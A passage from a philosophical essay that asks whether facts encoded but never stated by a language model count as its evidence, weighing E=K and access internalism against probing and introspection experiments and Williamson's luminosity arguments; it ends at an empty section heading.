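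Davies's account helps to distinguish the variants of the interaction case because it requires the encoded fact to have some effect. But tacit knowledge may not be the kind of knowledge that E=K requires. Budding mentions two doubts without trying to resolve them. First, speakers of a language may follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it, and knowing a fact seems to require the relevant concepts. Second, tacit states tend to serve one narrow purpose, such as forming sentences, whereas beliefs can serve many.

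The worry about concepts seems less serious for medicines than for grammar. A model that can explain what an interaction is, and what A and B are for, has the relevant concepts if any language model does. But the worry about narrowness is especially serious for latent facts, because by definition the model fails to use them for at least one obvious purpose, answering a direct question.

### Knowledge without confidence

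A model that never states a fact may not seem to believe it. Some philosophers think that knowledge doesn't require belief, usually because of an example Colin Radford published in 1966. Jean says he knows no English history. In a quiz, he gives 1603 as the year Elizabeth I died and thinks he is guessing, but he once learned the date and has forgotten learning it. Radford concluded that Jean knows when she died although he doesn't believe it. One can reply that Jean does believe it without realising, since his answer came from memory, or that he doesn't know it.

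If Radford is right, a model could know about the interaction even if it expressed doubt whenever it mentioned it. But Jean gives the right date when asked and lacks only confidence in it, whereas the model in the interaction case asserts something false. Jean would be a much less convincing example of knowledge if he had confidently answered 1601, or if he had given 1,000 wrong answers in a row while a brain scan ranked 1603 first. The example therefore best supports attributing knowledge to the model in the variant where another question elicits the fact, and hardly supports it in the stored-only variant.

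Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have such representations. Models' activations carry information about the world and affect what the models produce. They also play a part in something like ordinary reasoning, and their structure can mirror what they represent, as when the activations for place names reflect where the places are. Training selects for them, somewhat as evolution selects for useful traits. The evidence about dispositions to act is less clear. Models that play games sometimes behave as if they were carrying out plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this settles whether the models' behaviour is stable enough for us to explain it by beliefs and desires.

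If it is an open question whether language models have beliefs, it is also an open question whether they know anything, unless knowledge doesn't require belief. E=K might then imply that language models have no evidence, not even the leaflet a user has just pasted into the conversation. Few people who ask about latent facts have such a general doubt in mind, so it is more useful to suppose that models can have beliefs and ask whether a latent fact could be among the things they believe.

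Goldstein and Levinstein locate a model's representations in its temporary activations, not in its weights. That needn't rule out stored beliefs. A sleeping pharmacist believes many things about medicines because she is disposed to think and act on them when she wakes, and weights could give a model similar dispositions. Whether a stored fact counts as a belief depends on how wide those dispositions are. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku combined separately stored facts to answer a question. If a model could likewise combine the encoded drug interaction with a patient's list of prescriptions and recommend a substitute for B, the encoded fact would do much of what a belief does. If a probe can find the fact but the model never combines it with anything, it is more like a sentence in a book than a belief.

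A model might believe that A and B interact even though it asserts that they are safe together. People sometimes hold conflicting beliefs, and what someone says is only one sign of what she believes. But the more often the model asserts that the combination is safe and acts accordingly, the more evidence of other kinds we need before saying that it also believes the opposite.

### Reliability and luck

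A true belief isn't knowledge if the believer reached it in an unreliable way. *Inside-Out* gives some idea of how reliable a model's internal ranking is. On average, the models' default answers were right for 21% of the questions. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose from the 1,000 sampled answers, the figure rose to 24%. When they also made sure that the right answer was among the choices, it reached 32%, so the answer the probe ranked first was still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

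These were difficult questions for small models, and a probe may miss information that a better method would find. One could also argue that the relevant process is narrower than "whatever the probe ranks first", since the probe may be very reliable when it scores one answer much higher than the rest. But without such a restriction, a fact that the model never states and the probe ranks first is more like a lucky hit than something the model knows. The experiments by Calderon and colleagues don't help settle this, because they tested whether models encode truths from Wikipedia, not how often models encode falsehoods in the same way.

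A belief can also come from a generally reliable source and still be true by luck. Suppose the model encodes the interaction only because A's name resembles that of a notoriously dangerous medicine. The information is true, but the model would have encoded the same thing if A and B had been harmless together. Researchers could test for this by checking how the model represents medicines with similar names that do not interact with B. If its activations mark those as dangerous too, the model doesn't know that A is. If they mark only the medicines that interact with B, and the training text included good sources on the subject, luck is a much less plausible explanation.

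Reasoning before answering can introduce luck in another way. In *Thinking to Recall*, Flash often recalled false facts while reasoning. On one set of questions, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact it had recalled was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. So the model sometimes recalled something false and still answered correctly. Bird holds that nobody gains knowledge by inference from a premise they don't know. On this view, if the model inferred its answer from the false fact, it didn't come to know the answer.

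However, the model may not have inferred the answer from anything. People sometimes remember the end of a song by humming the beginning, and getting a note wrong doesn't make the words they remember a lucky guess. Since even meaningless filler improved Flash's recall, some of what looks like inference in a model's reasoning may only help it recall the answer. If so, a false step makes a right answer less likely but doesn't automatically prevent that answer from being knowledge.

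### Would E=K count the interaction?

On E=K, the interaction should not count as evidence in the stored-only variant, because a fact that affects nothing the model says or does is neither a belief in any ordinary sense nor tacit knowledge. A probe that ranked "dangerous" above "safe" would not change this, even if the probe's own training had contributed nothing to the result. Showing that a real case is of this kind is harder, because a fact that fails to appear in 1,000 direct answers may still come out when the model reasons first or is asked a different question. The models in *Inside-Out* could have recalled some of their never-stated facts under those conditions.

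The variant in which the model uses information it cannot report is harder, because the information that makes it back down may be the interaction itself or only that the answer "they are safe" is doubtful. In the second case, the model could know at most that its answer is doubtful, and E=K would count that, rather than the interaction, as evidence.

Researchers could tell these apart by varying the objection. A model that encodes the interaction itself should back down more readily when a user mentions taking A and B on the same day than when the user complains about the price of B. It should also be more cautious about other medicines that contain B's active ingredient. A bare tendency to give in when challenged about A and B is not enough to show that the model knows about the interaction. But if the effects are this specific and the encoding is reliable, there is a reasonable case that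 the model knows about it and has it as evidence.

In the variant where another question elicits the fact, the interaction will usually count as evidence under E=K. A model that regularly names B among A's interactions when asked in different ways satisfies the belief condition about as well as a language model can. If it learned this from good medical sources and doesn't also list harmless medicines, its answer is reliable and not true by luck. It would fail Calderon and colleagues' test for knowledge because it gets the direct question wrong, but so would Jack, who knows that Beatrice Ogden lives in flat 23-H even though he can't say who lives there. The test is useful for measuring how dependable a model is, but it is too strict for knowledge in general.

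The case for knowledge is weaker if the model still calls the combination safe after writing the list. If a person did that, we would wonder whether she understood what she had written or had just repeated something she once read. If the model corrects itself as soon as the list appears, it is much more natural to say that it knew about the interaction when it gave its first answer.

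## Do language models have anything like reflective access?

Under access internalism, what counts as a language model's evidence depends on whether the model can reflect. In people, reflection covers reasoning, introspection and memory. The nearest counterpart in a network would be a process that lets the network reason with information it already has, without anyone supplying that information from outside. Language models do four things that might qualify.

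### Four candidates

The simplest candidate for reflective access is reading text that is already in the context window, such as a leaflet about A and B that a user has pasted in. Because the leaflet came from the user, reading it is more like perception than reflection, although it also resembles keeping something in mind. It doesn't show whether the model can reach facts in its weights.

In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, writing out reasoning before answering recovered many encoded facts that models could not recall directly, although nobody supplied the answers. Of the candidates for reflective access, this is the most like a person searching her memory. A common objection is that what a model writes need not match the process that produces its answer. As Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models can misdescribe the mechanisms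 they use to do calculations. This is less of a problem for access internalism than it may seem, because a pharmacist who remembers that A and B interact has that fact as evidence even if she is wrong about how she came to remember it.

A model can also judge an answer it has just proposed. As Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo example showed, judging can bring in stored information that answering leaves out. But judging is partly answering a second question on the same subject, which another model could do equally well, and the judgment may tell the model little. If the model concludes that "they are safe together" is probably wrong, it has learned that its answer is doubtful, but not that A and B interact.

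Finally, a model might report an internal state, as a person does when she says she is thinking about dinner. This comes closest to introspection in the ordinary sense, and most of the experiments are about it.

### Why a probe gives access only to researchers

Researchers can often read an internal state that the network can't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave lists of nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published versions from many stages of its training. While the model processed a list, they altered its activations at one of the sentences. They then asked the model which sentence it was, and trained a probe to answer the same question from the activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected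 from guessing.

The researchers trained the probe on 288 examples they had labelled, and they received its outputs. No part of the model receives those outputs, so the model can't use them to choose or revise an answer. Information of this kind can become available to the model later, since the finished base model located 89.6% of the alterations itself. But the probe reached 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. Nobody would credit that network with reflection, so a probe's success can't be enough to show reflection.

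### Privileged access

A correct report of an internal state isn't always introspection either. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly say that he has a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. He would still count as introspecting under the "lightweight" definition that Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had proposed, on which a model introspects whenever an internal state causes it to describe that state accurately. Song and colleagues instead require privileged access, meaning that the model's method must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

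Their experiments concerned temperature in a different sense, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Comşa and Shanahan had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models, asking sometimes for a factual sentence and sometimes for a crazy one. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, regardless of the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it from the same text.

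In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested models on grammar, which, unlike a temperature setting, is certainly in the weights. A model that has learned English grammar gives "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks". Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better. If its answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers its training started from. Across 21 open models, the study found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting words. The models did well on grammar by both methods, but the match between the two was weak, with correlations that never exceeded 0.25 even within a single model. A model seems able to write grammatically and answer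 questions about grammar without drawing on the same knowledge for both.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that models could predict their own behaviour better than another model could, but only after training them for the task. They trained each model on 30,000 example questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%). More training examples didn't close the gap.

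In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions of itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had merely memorised facts about itself.

But the ability was narrow. Trained models couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% against 76.5%). Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the second character. That would explain why they fail when the output is too long to work out internally.

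### Injected concepts

All these studies infer introspection from behaviour. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, instead put known content into a model's activations and checked whether the model could report it. He requires four things of a report. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written and can read. And the model must represent that it is in the state before saying so. He adds the last condition because a model could name its state without recognising anything about itself. If we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love", it might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because of the stimulation.

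To inject a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to its activations in a new conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say that it did before mentioning the word, and it had to identify the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when he injected the concept at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

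Models sometimes fail to report states that affect their output. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept affected what the model wrote, but the model didn't identify it, much as in the used-but-not-reportable variant of the interaction case. *All Quiet on the Neural Front (2026)* describes a more systematic failure with a state that represented pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could train the model to name it without error. But when they simply asked about it, the model hardly ever reported it more often than in control conditions, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

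Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for his fourth condition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may have noticed only that something was unusual. In Lindsey's design, the model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected something, so his results can't show whether the model detected the injected thought or just something unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt insisting that the model was obsessed with some word. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of real injections and in 48.5% of the trials where only the prompt was strange. When they offered "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance, and Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. They could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

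They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well as the models. One task was to predict how strongly a model's stored belief competed with a contrary claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B had been right about the stored belief 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the names involved was right 57% of the time. So a model could have succeeded at these tasks without using any information about its internal states.

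Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a network that produce such reports. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model for the position. Three smaller models named the right position in 44–66% of injected trials, while guessing would give 10%. When Zou and colleagues wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting it, the models rarely named its position, so they weren't just picking out odd words.

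The reports depended on two small groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. "Gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. Zou and colleagues tested this by giving the gate heads the outputs they would have had after an injection at one position, and giving the router heads the outputs they would have had after an injection at another. The model named the position used for the router heads in about 38–40% of trials and the position used for the gate heads in 3–5%.

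This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, but it doesn't show that the model represents its state as its own. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become too large. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without self-monitoring as they define it. The models that Zou and colleagues tested don't seem to follow a rule that simple, since random alterations of the same size as a concept left them below chance at naming the position. OLMo may follow something closer to such a rule. Half of the alterations in the experiment by Rubin and colleagues were random, so even if OLMo located every concept, it must have located nearly four in five of the random alterations to reach 89.6% overall.

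### Controlling an internal state

People can sometimes change an internal state as well as notice it. In neurofeedback experiments, a participant watches a score computed from her brain activity and learns to raise it without knowing what it measures. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues tried this with four Llama and Qwen models in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). Each model had to output the same sentence 50 times. After each turn, a probe scored the model's activations, for example on how positive they were, and the model was shown the score. Since the words never changed, the model could raise its score only by changing its internal state.

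The models showed no reliable control over their activations. With sentences about sentiment, the activations became more positive over the session whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. The score had statistically significant effects for some models and datasets, but these were small and inconsistent. Lindsey found that models represent a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but the instruction included the word, whereas Aoki and colleagues' models had to work out what to change from the score alone.

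A lack of control is weak evidence against access. A person can be aware of a headache without being able to make it go away. The probes were also right only 73% of the time on average, so the feedback was noisy. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that models can regulate their internal states at will than against the claim that they can report them.

### Results and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about what models can do, and further experiments could settle them. Binder and colleagues found that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, while the grammar study found none. But Binder and colleagues specially trained their models and did not control for how similar the compared models were. Nobody yet knows whether a model would keep this advantage over a very similar one. It is also unknown whether stronger models could tell an injected thought from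 a strange prompt. In Lindsey's experiments the most capable models did best, so a failure by Llama 3.1 70B is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the results. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions, but Singh and colleagues count it only if the model represents its own processing. There is a similar disagreement about self-simulation. A model that works out its answer and then reads off the second character satisfies Binder and colleagues' definition, but Singh and colleagues object that it only performs an ordinary computation and uses the result.

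Which definition matters for access internalism depends on what evidence is. If evidence consists of facts about the world, such as the fact that A and B interact, the pharmacist needs to be aware of the interaction but not of her own thinking. A model might then have access to its evidence without introspecting in any of these senses. It wouldn't need privileged access either, since a fact can be part of the pharmacist's evidence even if her colleagues know it just as well. If evidence consists of mental states, as Hila and many internalists hold, the model has to be aware of its own states, and Singh and colleagues' demand for self-representation is much more relevant.

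### Current states and stored facts

Lindsey, Zou and Rubin all tested whether a model can report something in its current activations. A latent fact may not be there, because it exists only in the weights until some input calls it up. A model could therefore detect every injected thought and still be unable to say that A interacts with B. Conversely, a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has retrieved a stored fact without reporting anything about itself.

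Research on whether models "know what they know" comes closer to the question about stored facts. In these experiments, before answering a question, a model predicts whether it will get it right. Binder and colleagues report that one such study compared self-prediction with prediction by other models of roughly GPT-3's level, and found mixed but generally positive results. However, Singh and colleagues point out that people's apparent insight into their own memories can come from shallow cues such as how familiar a topic feels. A model might likewise base its prediction on how obscure the question is. Even a model that correctly predicts it can answer may learn only that it has the fact, not what the fact is.

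The most direct evidence comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had randomly chosen preferences about five features, such as noise and price, and the training examples showed only the choices. They then asked the model in separate conversations how much each feature mattered to the character. The model couldn't infer the answers from common sense, because the preferences were random, or from its earlier choices, because it couldn't see them.

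After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By 3,000 steps, the fit between choices and intended preferences had risen only to 0.92, while the match between reports and choices had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So for part of its training, the model used stored information that it mostly couldn't report. This is the best laboratory counterpart to the used-but-not-reportable variant, although the information concerned fictional preferences rather than facts about medicines.

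Atkinson and colleagues think the difference lies in where the network stores the information. When they removed the trained changes one layer at a time, the later version responded five or six layers before the earlier one did, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Perhaps the parts of the network that put information into words can use only what is available early enough. A smaller model with 40 layers couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. In a comparison of 32 pairs of models, those that reported accurately also used more similar components for choosing and reporting than those that didn't.

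Singh and colleagues doubt that earlier experiments of this type show introspection, because a model might retrieve a stored description of its preferences instead of monitoring how it decides. But for an access internalist, a latent fact counts as evidence if the model can retrieve it, since memory is part of reflection. This view has the awkward result that a model could gain evidence between two stages of training because information moved a few layers, even though its choices hardly changed.

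### If a model cannot reflect at all

If none of the four candidates counts as reflection, then access internalism, read literally, implies that language models have no evidence. A model with the leaflet in its context window would have no more evidence against combining A and B than a model without it. Anyone who thinks models have beliefs will find this hard to accept. The objection resembles a familiar one about animals and infants.

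A dog that hears its owner's car expects the owner to come in. A one-year-old who sees a toy disappear under a blanket looks for it there. Both seem to have evidence for a reasonable belief, but neither can consider what its evidence is. If evidence requires reflection, neither has any, so neither belief is justified, and if knowledge requires justification, the dog doesn't know that its owner is home.

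Some internalists accept this and say that animals and infants have something else of value. Sosa's animal knowledge, which Hila attributes to language models, would be an example. But we distinguish a dog that expects its owner because it heard the car from one that expects its owner for no reason. Reliability may explain part of this difference, but it is natural to say that the first dog has evidence and the second doesn't.

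A more popular reply is that access demands much less than the objection assumes. The dog needs to be aware of the sound, but not of the fact that the sound is evidence. Feldman and Conee's expert birdwatcher likewise needs no opinion about what justifies what. This reply works well for what an animal is experiencing now, but less well for what it remembers, such as where it buried a bone, unless smelling the garden and recalling the place already counts as reflection. Smithies answers the objection differently, by requiring only that an agent have justification for beliefs about its own justification, even if it can't form those beliefs. An infant can meet that condition, but then access is no longer an ability the infant has. Mentalists avoid the problem by dropping the access requirement.

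These replies are harder to apply to language models. The modest reply relies on the dog's experience of the sound, and it is disputed whether models experience anything. The complaint that internalism asks for too much sophistication suits an infant, which may be aware of its evidence without having any concept of evidence. It hardly fits a model that can write at length about justification, though the model may lack that awareness. Most people are sure that a dog can have a reasonable belief, but far fewer are sure that a model can, so denying that models can counts less against internalism.

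Access internalists could also restrict their theory to reflective agents. The theory would then be compatible with an externalist view that counts a latent fact as a model's evidence. But we would need a second theory for dogs, infants and models, and if that theory worked well, it would be hard to explain why adult humans need a different one. Language models are also hard to exempt on these grounds, because they give reasons and revise their answers when someone challenges them.

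### A functional substitute

The internalist can instead ask what reflection does for people and look for something that does the same in a network. When the pharmacist thinks of the interaction, she can weigh it against other facts, use it to answer new questions and tell someone about it. Research at Anthropic suggests that some information in language models has a similar status. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the researchers developed a way to identify, from a model's activations, the concepts it is ready to put into words. They argue that these concepts are available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of the model's processing is automatic and inaccessible. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the reportable part lies in a band of intermediate layers. This would fit Atkinson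 and colleagues' suggestion that information stored too late in the network can't reach the processes that report it.

A substitute for reflective access has to be demanding enough to keep internalism distinct from its rivals. If any influence on a model's behaviour counted as access, the encoded interaction would be evidence as soon as it made the model back down, and internalists would have given up their restriction on evidence. A better standard is that the model can use the information in open-ended reasoning without the user having to ask exactly the right question. The leaflet meets this standard, as does a fact that the model brings up itself while reasoning, but a fact that only a probe can find does not.

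Internalists who think that awareness has to be conscious will reject any purely functional substitute. They can point to the demon's victim, who seems reasonable partly because her experiences are just like ours. But the argument from guidance supports the substitute fairly well, because it requires that an agent be able to take account of its evidence, and a model can take account of a leaflet whether or not the model is conscious of it. Some of the reasons for access internalism therefore support the substitute, and others don't. I would not expect every internalist to accept it, but it leads to more sensible conclusions about language models than saying that they have no evidence at all.

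On this standard, the interaction is not evidence in the used-but-not-reportable variant, and better introspection might not change that. Singh and colleagues cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that models can detect that something has disturbed their activations but can't reliably identify it, and often guess a common word. A model with this ability might detect that something was making it hesitate about A and B. It would have a reason to doubt its answer, and perhaps to look up the two medicines, but the fact that they interact still wouldn't be part of its evidence.

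## Can any agent always tell what its evidence is?

People may not have the kind of access to their evidence that internalists require of language models. Williamson argues that nobody can always tell what evidence she has, even by thinking carefully. This conflicts with the natural assumption that a person can always do so, even though she can misjudge the world. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever an agent is in it, the agent is in a position to know that it is. He thinks that only trivial conditions are luminous, such as those that hold in every possible situation. On his view, neither feeling cold nor having a particular piece of evidence is luminous.

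### The slowly warming morning

Someone wakes at dawn feeling freezing. She warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, and all morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, divides the morning into moments a millisecond apart and sets out Williamson's argument as four claims that can't all be true:

1. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
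2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She doesn't feel cold at noon.

The first claim follows if feeling cold is luminous. Luminosity guarantees only that when she feels cold, she is in a position to know it. But she is doing all she can to settle whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know it, she does know it.

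She feels cold at dawn, so by the first claim she knows that she does. By the second, she still feels cold a millisecond later. By the first, she knows that too, so she feels cold a millisecond after that. If we repeat this for every millisecond of the morning, we conclude that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth claim. The last two claims only describe the morning, so one of the first two must be false, and Williamson rejects the first.

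Williamson defends the second claim by arguing that knowledge has to be safe from error. Someone knows something only if there is no very similar situation in which she would believe it falsely. This reason is separate from the reasoning in the ancient paradox of the heap, which the claim resembles, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Srinivasan gives the example of a man who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, when a prankster has put up a screen that shows rain. If the rain had just stopped, he would have believed the same thing, so he doesn't know that it is raining. Similarly, a millisecond after the last moment at which the woman feels cold, she could easily still believe that she feels cold. Her belief at that last cold moment is therefore true but not safe enough to be knowledge.

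Williamson also has a shorter argument, in *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), against the idea that an agent has the same evidence in any two situations it can't tell apart. He imagines a long series of rods in which nobody can see any difference in length between neighbours, although the first is obviously shorter than the last. If a person had the same evidence whenever she couldn't distinguish two situations, her evidence would be the same for the first rod as for the second, the same for the second as for the third, and so on. She would then have the same evidence about the first rod as about the last, which is absurd. The argument affects anyone who says that two models have the same evidence merely because neither could tell which of the two it was, but it doesn't affect mentalists.

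### A glance at an unmarked clock

Williamson (2013) applies this to evidence in *Very Improbable Knowing*, using the example of a clock with one hand and an unmarked face. Suppose the hand can point to any of 60 positions and is now at position 23. You glance at it from across the room and can tell where it is to within two positions either way, so you know that it is between 21 and 25, but nothing more precise.

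You know that the hand is between 21 and 25, but you don't know that you know it. For all you know, the hand is at 24. If it were, you would know only that it was between 22 and 26, so you wouldn't know that it was between 21 and 25. According to E=K, then, you have a piece of evidence without being able to tell that you have it.

This is a counterexample to the KK principle, which says that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Williamson finds a strong form of the principle in John Cook Wilson, an Oxford professor of logic until 1915, who thought that awareness of knowing had to be part of knowing. The principle fails in an uninteresting way when someone has never considered whether she knows something. In the clock example, it fails however hard you think about the question.

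The failure can be extreme. Suppose that all five positions from 21 to 25 are equally probable on your evidence. You know that the hand is between 21 and 25 only if it is at 23, so the probability on your evidence that you have this piece of evidence is 1/5. If you can locate the hand to within *h* positions, the probability is 1/(2*h* + 1). Now divide the same dial into 3,600 positions without improving your eyesight. You can then locate the hand to within 120 positions, and the probability falls to 1/241, or about 0.4%, so it is almost certain on your evidence that you lack a piece of evidence that you have.

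An earlier, simpler argument against the KK principle uses people like Jean, who gives the right date but thinks he is guessing. Williamson thinks such a person may well know the date, but he notes that internalists can deny this. They can't so easily deny that a glance at a clock gives people some inexact knowledge. The problem remains even if evidence is something other than knowledge, because there would still be a limit to how precisely your evidence located the clock's hand, and the same calculation would apply with a different margin.

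*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that this leaves out ordinary errors of observation. If the hand is at 23, you might read it as 21, and then you would know at most that it was between 19 and 23. What you know would depend on your reading, not directly on the hand's position. If you could be sure of your reading and of how far off it might be, you could work out exactly what you knew.

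But people may not always be sure of their readings. Williamson points out that two neighbouring positions of the hand might look different to you in a way you couldn't detect. The difficulty would then be about how the hand looks to you rather than where it is. The objection can't just assume that people have perfect access to how things look or feel to them, because the example of the slowly warming morning was meant to settle whether they do.

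Under E=K, an agent can also lack evidence without being able to tell. A brain in a vat doesn't know that it has hands, but, as Williamson says, it is in no position to know that it doesn't know this. This failure of access is much larger than the one in the clock case, but only those who already think evidence must be true will accept that it occurs. It also involves evidence that an agent wrongly thinks it has, whereas a latent fact would be evidence that an agent has without realising it.

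### Feelings that depend on judgments

In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker objects that safety alone doesn't support the claim linking neighbouring moments. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar situations. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief about it. Such perfect timing would be luck if her belief were about whether the air outside was below a certain temperature. But feeling cold may partly consist in being disposed to judge that one feels cold, at least after careful attention, and then the timing would be no accident.

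Berker doesn't try to prove that feelings and judgments are linked so closely, but he thinks there must be some link. He finds it impossible that a person's beliefs about his experiences could be completely at odds with them, for example that he could believe he had a splitting headache when he had no headache at all. His main point is that people who think feelings are luminous usually do so because they believe in a link of this kind, so Williamson can't assume that there isn't one.

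Srinivasan defends Williamson in two stages. In the first, Srinivasan supposes that there is no such link. Even if the woman happens to stop believing at the right moment, she could easily have gone on believing for another millisecond. People are generally disposed to believe the same things in very similar situations. For example, someone who believes that there are a lot of marbles in a jar of 1,000 is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. This disposition is enough to make the woman's last true belief unsafe.

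If there is a link, Srinivasan relies on confidence instead of belief. She proposes that someone doesn't know something if they would be almost as confident of it in a very similar situation where it is false. In her example, Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns, but only the nearer row is real. Mirra counts as believing something if she is at least 70% confident of it. She is 70% confident that the nearer row consists of barns and 69% confident that the farther row does. She therefore has no false belief, yet it seems odd to say that she knows the nearer row consists of barns. The woman is in the same position at the last moment she feels cold, because a millisecond later she will be nearly as confident that she feels cold when she no longer does.

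The example isn't decisive, because we may hesitate to say that Mirra knows just because 70% confidence is not very high. Berker also rejects this standard of reliability. A light that turns red when a room gets too hot can be dependable even if it changes colour gradually. If a person's confidence fades along with her feeling of cold, and drops below the level needed for belief exactly when the feeling stops counting as cold, it is hard to see what is unreliable about her. Srinivasan replies that confidence that rises and falls with the facts can still be far from ideal. Henry's confidence that a glass is at least half full always matches how full it is, so he is 20% confident even when the glass is obviously only a fifth full. But Berker can say that knowledge requires enough reliability, not as much as possible. *Some Problems with the Anti-Luminosity-Argument* (Vanrie 2020) maintains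 that no version of Williamson's argument, including Srinivasan's, has yet succeeded.

Even if Berker is right about feelings, his reply is little help to an internalist who thinks evidence includes facts about the world. Whether a network encodes the interaction between A and B doesn't depend on whether it judges that it does, and in the interaction case its judgment doesn't match what it encodes.

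### Justification that an agent cannot use

Internalists could instead stop requiring that agents be able to *know* what their evidence is. Berker notes that the argument relies on knowledge having to be safe from error. Justified belief doesn't have to be, since people can have justified beliefs that are false. So perhaps anyone who feels cold is always in a position to believe with justification that she does, even when she can't know it.

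Smithies argues in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* that this reply needs more work. Suppose an agent can always justifiably believe that a condition holds when it does, and that it doesn't hold when it doesn't. If she had a justified false belief that it holds, she could also justifiably believe that it doesn't, and could combine the two into a justified belief in a contradiction. That is implausible, so justified beliefs about such a condition would always be true, as knowledge is, although justified belief and knowledge were supposed to differ in this respect.

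Smithies also argues that experience can be more precise than judgment. A person's experience might represent an exact shade of red, say red-48, even though she does no better than chance at judging whether it is red-48 or red-49. If she judges that it is red-48 and happens to be right, her belief isn't justified.

Smithies's own solution is to distinguish the beliefs that someone can properly form from those she has justification to hold. Her poor discrimination limits what she can properly believe about the shade, but it doesn't follow that it limits what she has justification to believe. Williamson's argument may therefore show only that the first kind of access is imperfect. This fits Smithies's thesis that an agent who has justification to believe something always has justification to believe that she has that justification.

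But if access doesn't require any ability to form the relevant beliefs, as this defence holds, then a model's inability to reach the latent interaction by reflection doesn't show that the interaction isn't part of its evidence. Smithies has another way to exclude it, since he suggests that perhaps only conscious experiences are accessible in his sense. The verdict then depends on whether the model is conscious, and of what, rather than on how well it can reflect.

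### Approximate access

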